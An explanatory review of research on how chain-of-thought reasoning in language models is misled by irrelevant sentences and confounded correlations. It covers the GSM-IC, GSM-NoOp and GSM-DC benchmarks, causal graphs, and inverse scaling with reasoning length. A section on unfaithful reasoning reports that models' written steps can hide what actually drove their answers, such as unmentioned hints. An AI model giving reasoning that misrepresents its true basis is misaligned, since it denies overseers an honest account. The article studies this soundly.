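# When chain-of-thought reasoning treats irrelevant or confounded context as a cause

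## What it means for a chain of thought to link irrelevant context to a conclusion

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text so far. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 without intermediate steps, but reached the correct answer, 9, when it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

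A chain of thought links irrelevant context to a conclusion when one of its steps uses a fact from the prompt that has no bearing on the question. A related error occurs when the prompt reports that two things occur together and a step claims that one causes the other. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research on distraction. Psychologists found that irrelevant information lowers the problem-solving accuracy of some children and adults, and Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that distracting sentences caused question-answering systems to make mistakes. With a chain of thought, the bad inference can appear in a written sentence that readers can inspect.

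### Prompting for steps and training for them

Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. In most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight problems with written-out solutions before the new question, and the model answered in the same form. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Models far below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and tended to write fluent but illogical steps. Also in 2022, Kojima and colleagues replaced the worked problems with the sentence "Let's think step by step".

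Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought by default, usually in a separate stream before the visible answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates these models to OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Training typically includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking the result.

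This difference affects the study of distraction in two ways. Someone who prompts for steps can choose the worked examples and include one whose solution ignores an irrelevant fact, whereas a reasoning model has to learn to do this in training. A reasoning model's steps may also be hidden. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has not published the raw chains of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy, so outside researchers often have only a summary and the final answer.

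Written steps might help with irrelevant material because a solution that computes only what the question needs leaves out irrelevant facts. Wei and colleagues did not discuss this. They argued that the method splits a problem into parts, spends more computation on problems with more parts, and leaves a record that a person can search for mistakes. Shi and colleagues wrote a demonstration that leaves out an irrelevant fact. Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, Liz has 4 peaches, and the question is how many apples "they" have together. The worked solution adds 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12 without mentioning Liz. Least-to-most prompting, in which the model first lists subproblems and then solves them in order, goes a little further because the listing steers the model towards relevant subproblems. Relevance filtering goes further still by adding a separate step, before any answering starts,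 to choose what bears on the question.

Reasoning in steps can also make irrelevant context more harmful, because each step joins the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a stray fact in an early step remains there for later ones. In another of Shi and colleagues' problems, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so she spends $48 on soap in a year. They added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. Under least-to-most prompting, the model included the irrelevant number in its first subproblem, which was how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months, and its final answer was $960. Longer chains give irrelevant facts more chances to enter the reasoning, and a fall in accuracy as a model reasons for longer is called inverse scaling with reasoning length.

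### Irrelevant premises and unsupported causes

A distractor is material in the prompt that is not needed to reach the correct answer and does not change it, even if it is on the same topic as the question. Some papers call it a "red herring" or "noise". A hard negative is a distractor written to resemble the question so that it looks useful. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as this resemblance grew, reasoning models wrote more tokens and got fewer answers right.

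A spurious link is a step that uses a distractor as a premise or asserts a causal relation that the evidence does not support. Papers often conflate these two errors, which need separate examples.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) contains the standard example of an irrelevant premise. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, both 2024 models since replaced by newer ones, each wrote a step subtracting the five small kiwis and answered 185. The premise was true and the arithmetic was correct, and neither model made a causal claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data contained many similar problems in which such a remark did call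 for subtraction.

A chain of thought can also use relevant context but infer a cause that the context doesn't support. In an invented example based on a textbook correlation, a prompt gives a town's monthly records, in which burglaries rise and fall with ice-cream sales, and asks what the council should do. A model writes, "Ice-cream sales drive burglaries, so restricting sales will reduce them." The figures are accurate and relevant to the question, but the inference fails because warm weather can raise both. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) summarizes the faulty rule as "α co-occurs with β ⇒ α causes β". The closely related post hoc fallacy concludes that X caused Y because X came before Y. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) expresses that rule as temporal(X, Y) ⇒ X → Y.

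The two errors need different remedies. Deleting the remark about small kiwis makes the problem easier and loses nothing. Without the monthly figures, though, the model would have nothing to reason about, so it has to keep them and either decline to draw the conclusion or bring in a variable that the prompt never mentions. Scoring also differs, because Oliver's total is 190 whatever the prompt adds about size, whereas the right response to the council may be that the records are not enough to decide the question. A single step can contain both errors, as when a model predicts a student's grade from a trait that has nothing to do with grades and defends the choice by claiming that the trait causes the grade.

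### Confounders and colliders

Epidemiologists draw causal claims as graphs in which each variable is a point and each arrow is a direct effect. Three points are enough for the cases that matter here. Put a suspected cause E on the left, an outcome D on the right and a further variable between them. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* distinguishes the patterns by which way the arrows run:

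- E → M → D. The arrows run straight through, and the middle variable is a mediator: E affects D by way of M.
- E ← C → D. Both arrows leave the middle, and C is a confounder, a common cause of E and D. The two correlate although neither need cause the other. Temperature does this for ice cream and burglaries.
- E → S ← D. Both arrows point into the middle, and S is a collider, a common effect. The name comes from the two arrows colliding there. This pattern by itself produces no correlation between E and D.

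Confounders and colliders require opposite treatment. Conditioning on a variable means examining the data separately at each of its values, either by restricting the sample or by adjusting statistically. Conditioning on a confounder removes the correlation it produced. If temperature fully explains the correlation between ice-cream sales and burglaries, sales no longer predict burglaries among months of equal temperature. Conditioning on a collider can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose diabetes and broken legs are unrelated in the population, and either can put a person in hospital. Inpatients without a broken leg must be there for some other reason, so diabetes is more common among them than among inpatients with one. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this hospital version Berkson's bias.

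Selecting who gets into a study can be enough to condition on a collider, as *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* points out, so nobody has to run a regression for this to happen. A prompt that describes only inpatients has therefore conditioned on the collider, hospital admission, before the model writes its first step, and the wording may not draw attention to it.

### The same problem with and without the distractor

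Most of the evidence on distractors comes from paired comparisons. Researchers add material to a problem without changing its answer, run the same model with the same instructions on both versions, and compare accuracy. Shi and colleagues started from 100 GSM8K problems, used templates to insert one irrelevant sentence at a time, and checked by hand that the solution still held.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the clean problems to 72.4% with the irrelevant sentence added, a drop of 22.6 percentage points, or 24% in relative terms. With only the "step by step" instruction, the same model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 29.0%, a smaller drop in points (15.0) but a larger one in relative terms (34%). Shi and colleagues therefore also report a normalised accuracy, the score with the added sentence divided by the clean score, which is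 76.2% in the first case and 65.9% in the second.

If an added sentence is the only difference between two versions of a problem, the design can show that the sentence caused a drop in accuracy. Any other difference could also contribute to the drop. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found such a difference when they re-examined the main *GSM-Symbolic* test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues had rewritten GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. The new numbers were systematically larger, so harder arithmetic could explain part of the measured drop. Of 20 open-weight models, 8 showed a statistically significant change under the original prompt, and number size accounted for half of those. The re-analysis also did not treat the fifty variants of each question as independent observations.

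Długosz and colleagues left the problems with irrelevant clauses out of their study, so it doesn't test the kiwi result. But Mirzadeh and colleagues built those problems from the same templates, so comparing them with the original GSM8K questions may mix the effect of the template with the effect of the clause. The same templated problem without the clause is a cleaner baseline. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. If some of those successes were lucky, almost any edit would lower the score a little.

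Adding irrelevant context does not always lower accuracy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) holds a four-step deduction fixed and adds irrelevant rules around it. Several open models, among them phi-4-reasoning-plus, qwen3.5-9b and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, answered every problem correctly even with 128 such rules in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 65% at 64 rules for the reasoning model deepseek-r1:14b, and to 90% at 32 rules for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The drop depends on the model, the task and the kind of distractor, so a figure for one combination does not carry over to others.

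The paired design cannot show that the written steps did the harm, because accuracy falls whether the distractor acts through the steps, which would make them a mediator in the sense above, or directly on the answer. The direct route exists. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of at most 8 billion parameters on next-token prediction, with no written steps. In their running example, "The capital of Germany is", they measured the logit of "Berlin", which is the raw score the model gives that word before it converts scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit by 1.1, while "The capital of France is Paris", which is equally unnecessary, raised it by 1.8. A one-word test on small models cannot show how much of a large reasoning model's error takes this route.

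Reading the steps in a chain of thought can help show where an error occurs, but it may not show what caused it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) introduces a benchmark that adds distractors to a graph of the problem's quantities, so that an evaluator can check every step as well as the final answer and find the error. In tests of models that take images as well as text, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that wrong answers mention the distractor much more often than right ones. This correlation suggests a link between the mention and the mistake, but a confusing image could produce both. Determining whether one causes the other requires experiments that change the steps while keeping the prompt fixed.

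### Spurious links and unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought is unfaithful when the written steps did not produce the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that such steps can mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer, even when writing them improves its performance. Unfaithfulness differs from a spurious link, although irrelevant context can cause both.

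In an Anthropic experiment described in the newsletter article *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought often didn't mention them. In the kiwi problem, by contrast, the model writes the bad premise that the five small kiwis must be subtracted, and its answer of 185 follows from that premise.

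In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) model chain-of-thought reasoning as a causal graph whose three variables are the instruction, the steps and the answer. Ideally, the instruction shapes the steps and the steps alone determine the answer, which makes the steps a mediator. In another pattern, the instruction produces both the steps and the answer, and neither affects the other. The instruction is then a confounder, and any agreement between the steps and the answer comes only from their shared source. Bao and colleagues distinguish two symptoms. In an inconsistent response, the steps do not match the answer, which a careful reader can notice. In an unfaithful response, the steps differ from the true reason for the answer but may still match the answer perfectly.

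So a visible spurious link might itself be unfaithful. The subtraction may have led o1-mini to 185, or the wording of the problem may have led it there directly, with the subtraction added as a plausible justification. The transcript is the same in both cases, but correcting the subtraction would change the answer only in the first. The unmentioned hints are a harder problem, because someone who checks every line of the chain may find no step to correct.

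## Arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence

Much of the research on distractors uses school arithmetic, where every problem has one correct answer and a reader can check the working line by line. The main benchmarks appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores below are out of date, but the designs are still useful for understanding what such a test can establish.

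### GSM-IC: one added sentence

Shi and colleagues called their 2023 set of paired problems GSM-IC, short for Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context. Their templates for the irrelevant sentences had blanks for a person and a number. They varied whether the sentence stayed on the problem's topic and whether the person was a stranger or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem. They also varied whether the number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range.

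In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. An on-topic irrelevant sentence gives the distance that Jeanne's neighbour rides to the bus station every day, and an off-topic one gives Ada's shoe size. Adding sentences like these turned 100 original problems into 58,052, and Shi and colleagues ran their tests on a sample of 4,000.

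They compared the prompting methods described earlier with program prompting, in which the model writes a short Python program and a computer runs it. They also tried self-consistency, which draws 20 solutions from the model and takes the most common answer. The results for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, in per cent, were:

| Prompting method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Originals solved with every sentence tried |
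|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5 |
| "Step by step" instruction only | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1 |
| Chain of thought, 20 solutions | 96.0 | 88.1 | 30 |
| Least-to-most, 20 solutions | 99.0 | 93.4 | 45 |

Program prompting lost 28.6 percentage points, more than any other method. Python doesn't make arithmetic errors, so the added sentence must have changed how the model set up the calculation.

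The last column is a strict standard because the model had to get every variant of a problem right, and the sample held about 40 variants of each on average. More variants would push the figure lower. Still, the column shows that errors cluster on particular problems. The model got every variant right on 6 of the 100 problems, whereas if each variant had an independent 72.4% chance of success, the chance of 40 correct answers in a row would be about 2.5 in a million.

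Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy more when they resembled the problem. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of a character (68.3%) than when it mentioned a stranger (76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less, with accuracy at 70.2% for numbers similar to those in the problem and 74.6% for others.

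Using the irrelevant number was a common error, but some wrong answers didn't use it. In the problem about Maria's soap, where least-to-most prompting led to $960, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting led to $96. The model copied the sentence about the neighbour's shampoo into its steps, then multiplied $8 by 12 without accounting for each bar lasting two months. It didn't use the neighbour's 10 months in the calculation. This isn't a spurious link in the sense used here, because no step treats the distractor as a premise, but it still counts towards the drop in accuracy. That drop therefore overstates how often models build on the irrelevant fact.

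Despite the irrelevant sentence, at least one of 20 sampled solutions was correct for 99.7% of the problems, under both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. Adding the sentence about Liz's peaches to the worked example at the start of the prompt raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8% and program accuracy from 54.4% to 62.2%. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information also helped.

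Another benchmark, GSM-Plus (2024), inserted sentences on the problem's topic. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), these sentences lowered accuracy even in the larger and more advanced models of the time.

### GSM-NoOp: remarks about the quantities themselves

The distractors in GSM-IC mostly described other people, while those in GSM-NoOp, part of *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), described the things the solver has to count or price. The name refers to a "no-op" in computing, an instruction that does nothing.

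The problem about Oliver's kiwis comes from this benchmark. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B correctly calculated Sunday's count as 2 × 44 = 88, but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis to get 83, which made their total 185 instead of 190. o1-mini wrote "We need to subtract them from the Sunday total" without giving a reason.

In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The task is to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. He owes $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. Mirzadeh and colleagues also saw models treat the word "discount" as a signal to multiply, whatever the context. In each case, the models seem to have chosen an operation because the problem contained a word that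 often goes with it in school problems.

Measured against the same templated problems without the remark, the published scores give these drops:

| Model (2024) | Without the remark (%) | With the remark (%) | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% |
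| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 75% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |

The abstract of *GSM-Symbolic* gives the largest drop as 65%. That figure appears to be Phi-3-mini's fall from 83.7% on the original GSM8K test to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, which is 65.7 percentage points, or 78% in relative terms. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have identical published GSM-NoOp scores, as do the two versions of Gemma2-9B, which suggests that Mirzadeh and colleagues copied a result from one version to the other. Even so, the drops are far larger than the variation of about 4 or 5 points between the 50 sets of 100 problems used for each average.

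Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to make it obvious that the remark was irrelevant. They added eight worked solutions to the prompt, all for the same question but with different numbers and without the remark. Scores barely changed for the models that did well on ordinary problems, although some weaker models improved a great deal. When the eight solved problems each contained a remark to ignore, Llama-3-8B's score did not change and Phi-3's fell slightly. This conflicts with GSM-IC, where a single such example helped. The two studies used different models and different kinds of distractor, and either difference could explain the conflict.

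From these and other results, Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that current models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi subtraction looks like such imitation. But o1-preview still answered most of the problems correctly, losing 15 points compared with Phi-3-mini's 63. The scores better support the narrower conclusion that a remark resembling part of a familiar calculation often led the models of 2024 to perform that calculation, and led small models to do so much more often.

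### GSM-DC: counting distractors and checking each step

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) uses a benchmark of program-generated problems called GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context). The benchmark addresses two limits of irrelevant remarks written by hand. Such a remark is either present or absent, and someone has to read the solution to see what the model did with it.

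The program starts from a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity is needed to work out another. The arrows never form a loop. The program picks a path of the desired length through the graph as the solution, then turns a chosen number of unused points into distractors. Arrows may lead from the solution path to a distractor but not back, so a distractor can depend on the solution without affecting it. Finally, the program uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the distractors in among the rest.

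One of the resulting problems concerns supermarkets:

- The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that.
- The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets.

The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has, and the steps of the solution are 3, then 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16. The answer key gives 1 because GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that large numbers don't cause mistakes. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Another defines the Arts Campus's Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution, which makes it a hard negative, since it mentions everything the solver needs but isn't needed to find the answer.

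Because the graph records which quantities the answer requires, software can grade the steps. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that include every required quantity and no extraneous one. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct. Neither measure gives partial credit, so a solution that unnecessarily calculates the seafood total can fail even if its final answer is right.

The researchers tested six models, including xAI's Grok-3-Beta and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors. The prompt contained five worked examples and a background section that stated the relevant dependencies. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so many solutions that failed the step check still reached the correct answer.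 Some of those answers may have been lucky, since the problems used remainders after division by 5, which allow only five possible answers.

More steps made the distractors more harmful. The paper summarises this with a power law, in which the error rate E grows with the number of distractors m as

E ∝ m^δ

so that doubling the distractors multiplies the error rate by 2^δ. For Grok-3-Beta, δ was about 0.11 on two-step problems, which means 8% more errors for each doubling, and about 0.49 on five-step problems, which means 40% more. The exponent for five steps doesn't fit the step accuracies above. It implies that going from one distractor to fifteen should multiply the errors by 3.8, whereas Grok-3-Beta's errors rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Perhaps the exponent describes one of the other scores. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

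GSM-DC also can't separate the number of distractors from the length of the prompt, because every distractor adds a sentence.

The researchers then trained a model, though only a very small one, Llama-3.2-1B. The training set had 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, and the test problems had up to 22. A model trained without distractors had a step accuracy of 82.0% on problems without them, but 35.9% on problems with them. Training on problems with many distractors raised accuracy on problems with distractors to 78.0% and left accuracy on the others almost unchanged at 82.3%.

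The benefit of training with distractors depended on how many there were. A model trained on the lightest level reached 64.8% accuracy on problems with distractors but only 67.3% on problems without them, well below the model trained without distractors. None of the models did well on problems that had distractors and were longer than any in training (16 to 22 steps). The model trained on the lightest level scored 6.9% on these, compared with 13.2% for the model trained without distractors and 18.6% for the one trained with many.

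A search procedure further improved the best version, from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer problems. It used a second model, trained to score partial solutions, to select which steps to continue from. It is unclear whether any of these results hold for models hundreds of times larger, which have seen far more varied text.

### Sentences that can go with any problem

The distractors in GSM-DC share the problem's setting, such as a shop or campus. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for additions that would mislead a reasoning model on any problem. They had GPT-4o edit maths problems until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong, tried the successful edits on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and kept three that didn't depend on the problem. These were advice to save 20% of earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether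 the answer could be around 175. On 225 problems, R1 got 1.5% wrong without an addition. With the additions it got 4.5% wrong, counting a problem as wrong if any of the three misled the model.

Rajeev and colleagues claim in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in their results it left R1's error rate unchanged and raised that of a smaller model distilled from R1 by 24% in relative terms. By contrast, the question about 175 doubled R1's errors. These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper, which was revised that July.

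Even the threefold rise may partly reflect how failures were counted. A model that fails at random 1.5% of the time would fail at least once in three tries 4.4% of the time. If 1.5% is the rate for a single try, the combined figure could have been about the same even if the sentences had no effect. The increase for the question about 175 doesn't have this problem, but a rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only three or four errors, so three or four more would double it.

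The effect on length is easier to see. With an added sentence, R1's response more than doubled in length in 16% of cases, and o1's did in 10%. Longer responses take more time and cost more money, though longer reasoning does not by itself lower accuracy on GSM-IC.

### Evidence from newer models

The models above all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added fillers such as "um" and "you know" to GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and changed by less than 2 points for three other open models of similar size. Adding a wrong-key typo to a tenth of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 70.6%.

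Zhu and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 problems with typing errors. Its average score across four benchmarks fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on. Unlike a distractor, a typing error damages information that the solver needs, so this is a different kind of failure. The fillers are closer to distractors, but they contain no fact that a reasoning step could use, and in one experiment they added only four tokens to a typical problem.

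In the deduction tests described earlier, several small open models ignored 128 irrelevant rules, which suggests that at least some kinds of distractor have become much less of a problem. But an irrelevant rule in a deduction differs from a remark that resembles a subtraction. Finding out how often a current model would subtract the small kiwis requires running GSM-NoOp on that model rather than relying on the 2024 scores.

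### Would a sensible reader use the extra fact?

School problems seldom include irrelevant facts, so a reader may reasonably assume that every fact matters and look for a way to use it. A wrong answer on these benchmarks is therefore not necessarily a failure of reasoning.

Schoolchildren make this assumption too. In the "age of the captain" problem, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and pupils are asked how old the captain is. Many add the numbers and answer 36. They presumably don't believe that the animals determine the captain's age, but they have learned that a school problem has an answer and that they can get it from the numbers given. This problem differs from the one about Oliver's kiwis, which can be solved without the remark about size. The captain's age can't be worked out at all, so a pupil who trusts the question has only the numbers of animals to use.

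Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* that people write mathematics for other people, so details with no logical role can still carry meaning. Some of what researchers call brittleness in language models may be sensitivity to that meaning. The paper's experiments tested the effect of order, not distractors. GPT-4o wrote word problems from equations and then had to recover the equations. It recovered the original arrangement 52% of the time and the equivalent reversed one 0.2% of the time, so the wording of a problem carries more than its mathematics.

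The objection is strong for some items in GSM-NoOp. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3, and the question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $63 − $24 = $39. In a school problem, "if" normally introduces a condition that the solver should apply, so a careful person might well have left them out too.

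This explanation works less well for other problems. Liam's problem gives current prices and asks what he should pay now, so last year's discount is irrelevant on any reading. Nobody would think that Ada's shoe size affects how many tickets Jeanne needs, yet off-topic sentences like this still lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 14 points. The repeated sampling in GSM-IC is also hard to reconcile with a fixed interpretation. A reader who had decided that the extra fact mattered should use it every time, but the same model, given the same problem 20 times, almost always produced at least one solution that reached the intended answer.

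Giving people the same problems would be the best way to settle the matter, but the main results of GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp and GSM-DC contain no human scores. The closest comparison is in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), which took puzzles where the amount produced depends on the number of workers and changed them so that the people walk together, which makes their number irrelevant to the distance they cover. The models did considerably worse on the altered puzzles, and 52.8% of their wrong answers still used the number of people. Human participants found the altered puzzles easier than the originals.

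That is evidence against the idea that any reasonable reader would use a surplus number, at least when the number is this plainly irrelevant. It doesn't show that people would do well on the kiwi or sourdough problems, and the psychological studies mentioned earlier found that irrelevant information misleads some children and adults.

Treating every fact as useful may be reasonable for the textbook problems a model learned from, but it will often lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Shi and colleagues point out that problems outside exams usually come with related facts that may or may not matter, and the solver has to work out which ones do.

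## Counting and grade prediction as reasoning gets longer

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning makes a model less accurate when the prompt contains distractors. It keeps the distractors in the prompt and varies how long the model reasons, whereas the arithmetic benchmarks compare accuracy with and without a distractor.

They tested nine reasoning models, all since superseded. Three were Anthropic's (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) and three were OpenAI's (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3). The other three had open weights: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, and a compressed version of DeepSeek R1.

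### Requested budgets and free answers

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first, the prompt gave a budget, such as 1,024 or 16,384 tokens, along with a keyword ranging from "think" to "ultrathink" and an instruction in capitals to use all of the tokens. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the low, medium and high settings instead. For a budget of zero, they switched off the Claude models' reasoning and gave the open models an empty reasoning section. They could not turn off reasoning in OpenAI's models.

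The models did not follow the budgets closely, but they wrote more when the prompt asked for more. Gema and colleagues averaged all answers with the same requested budget, regardless of their actual length. Every question appeared at every budget, so a fall in accuracy at the larger budgets couldn't come from those budgets having harder questions.

The other method let the model choose how long to reason. The prompt asked for step-by-step analysis without mentioning a budget. The researchers drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and calculated accuracy separately for the shortest answers, the second shortest, and so on. Each rank included one answer from every question, so this method also kept question difficulty constant.

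But the ranking of free answers gives only a correlation, because nobody assigned the lengths. Suppose a model gives five answers to each question. One starts with a misunderstanding, is always the longest, and is wrong half the time, while the other four are always right. Accuracy would then be 100% for the four shorter ranks and 50% for the longest, even if the extra length did no harm, because the misunderstanding would be a confounder.

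A LessWrong commenter made this objection to the researchers' own summary, *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, arguing that confusion may cause both the length and the errors. The commenter applied it to the requested budgets because some answers within a budget run longer than others, but it fits the free answers better. With requested budgets, a confused and unusually long answer is still grouped by the budget in its prompt, much as a clinical trial can analyse patients by the treatment they were assigned rather than the one they took.

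Requesting a token budget could change the answer regardless of reasoning length, because a demand for 16,384 tokens of thought about a simple question may suggest that the question is hard. Gema and colleagues therefore also tried a milder prompt, in which they set a budget but told the model it didn't need to use all of it.

### Counting two things

Each counting question begins with two items, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Gema and colleagues inserted one to five distractors between the opening and the final question. In the Misleading Math version, the distractors were numerical statements, many about probabilities. In the Misleading Python version, they were code fragments that suggested another way of counting. Each version had 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors.

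With number distractors and little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. Its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer, both with requested budgets and in free answers. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, but only in its free answers. With five distractors, about 70% of its shortest answers were correct, compared with 30% of its longest, a difference far too big to be sampling noise over 500 questions. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 100% throughout, with a slight decline in its longer free answers.

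The directions of the trends for all nine models were:

| Model (2025) | Number distractors, larger budget | Number distractors, longer free answer | Code distractors, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| o3-mini, o3 | Steady | Steady or slight fall | Rose |
| o4-mini | Rose with several distractors | Fell with several distractors | Rose |
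| Qwen3-32B | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| QwQ-32B | Rose | Fell | Steady |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell | Steady |

The results for Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B show why the two methods should be interpreted separately. Both models became more accurate when the prompt asked for some reasoning instead of none, and then levelled off. But when they chose their own reasoning length, their longer answers were less accurate than their shorter ones. If length itself caused the errors, asking for more reasoning should also have lowered accuracy. A bad start that makes an answer both longer and wrong would explain the difference. It could also explain R1's drop in accuracy, since R1 showed no clear trend with requested budgets.

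The evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger for the Claude models, whose accuracy fell with both methods. Their accuracy also fell under the milder prompt, so the instruction to use every token can't fully explain the drop. Sonnet 3.7 became less accurate even with a single number distractor, while the two Claude 4 models did so only with several.

The steadiness of o3 is harder to interpret. Its reasoning on the number distractors was shorter than that of Opus 4 or R1, and Gema and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why it did well. It was not better at ignoring irrelevant material in general. With code distractors, o3 improved as its reasoning budget grew while Opus 4 dropped from nearly 100% to about 80%, but o3 was less accurate even after that drop. A flat or rising curve shows only that more reasoning did not lower accuracy, and the model may still make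 many mistakes.

The subject of the distractors also mattered. When Gema and colleagues replaced the puzzles and code with remarks about language model behavior, cognitive biases or the philosophy of perception, accuracy stayed near 100%, falling by at most about 2 percentage points. One remark was that 90% of models agree with the user's preference for a total of 4. Four is a possible count of fruit, so a tempting number alone isn't enough to mislead a model. The harmful distractors looked like part of a mathematics or programming problem.

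### What the models wrote

One Misleading Math question describes a person who has a board game and a video game. It gives a 13% probability that the games are imported and a 61% probability about which friends gave them. A friend says the person is very unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2.

With its separate reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4 listed these facts in its visible answer, identified the first sentence as the one that mattered, and answered 2. This was a short chain of thought, even though the prompt told the model not to think. A reasoning budget of zero therefore doesn't always produce an answer without steps, and the comparison here is between a short chain and a long one.

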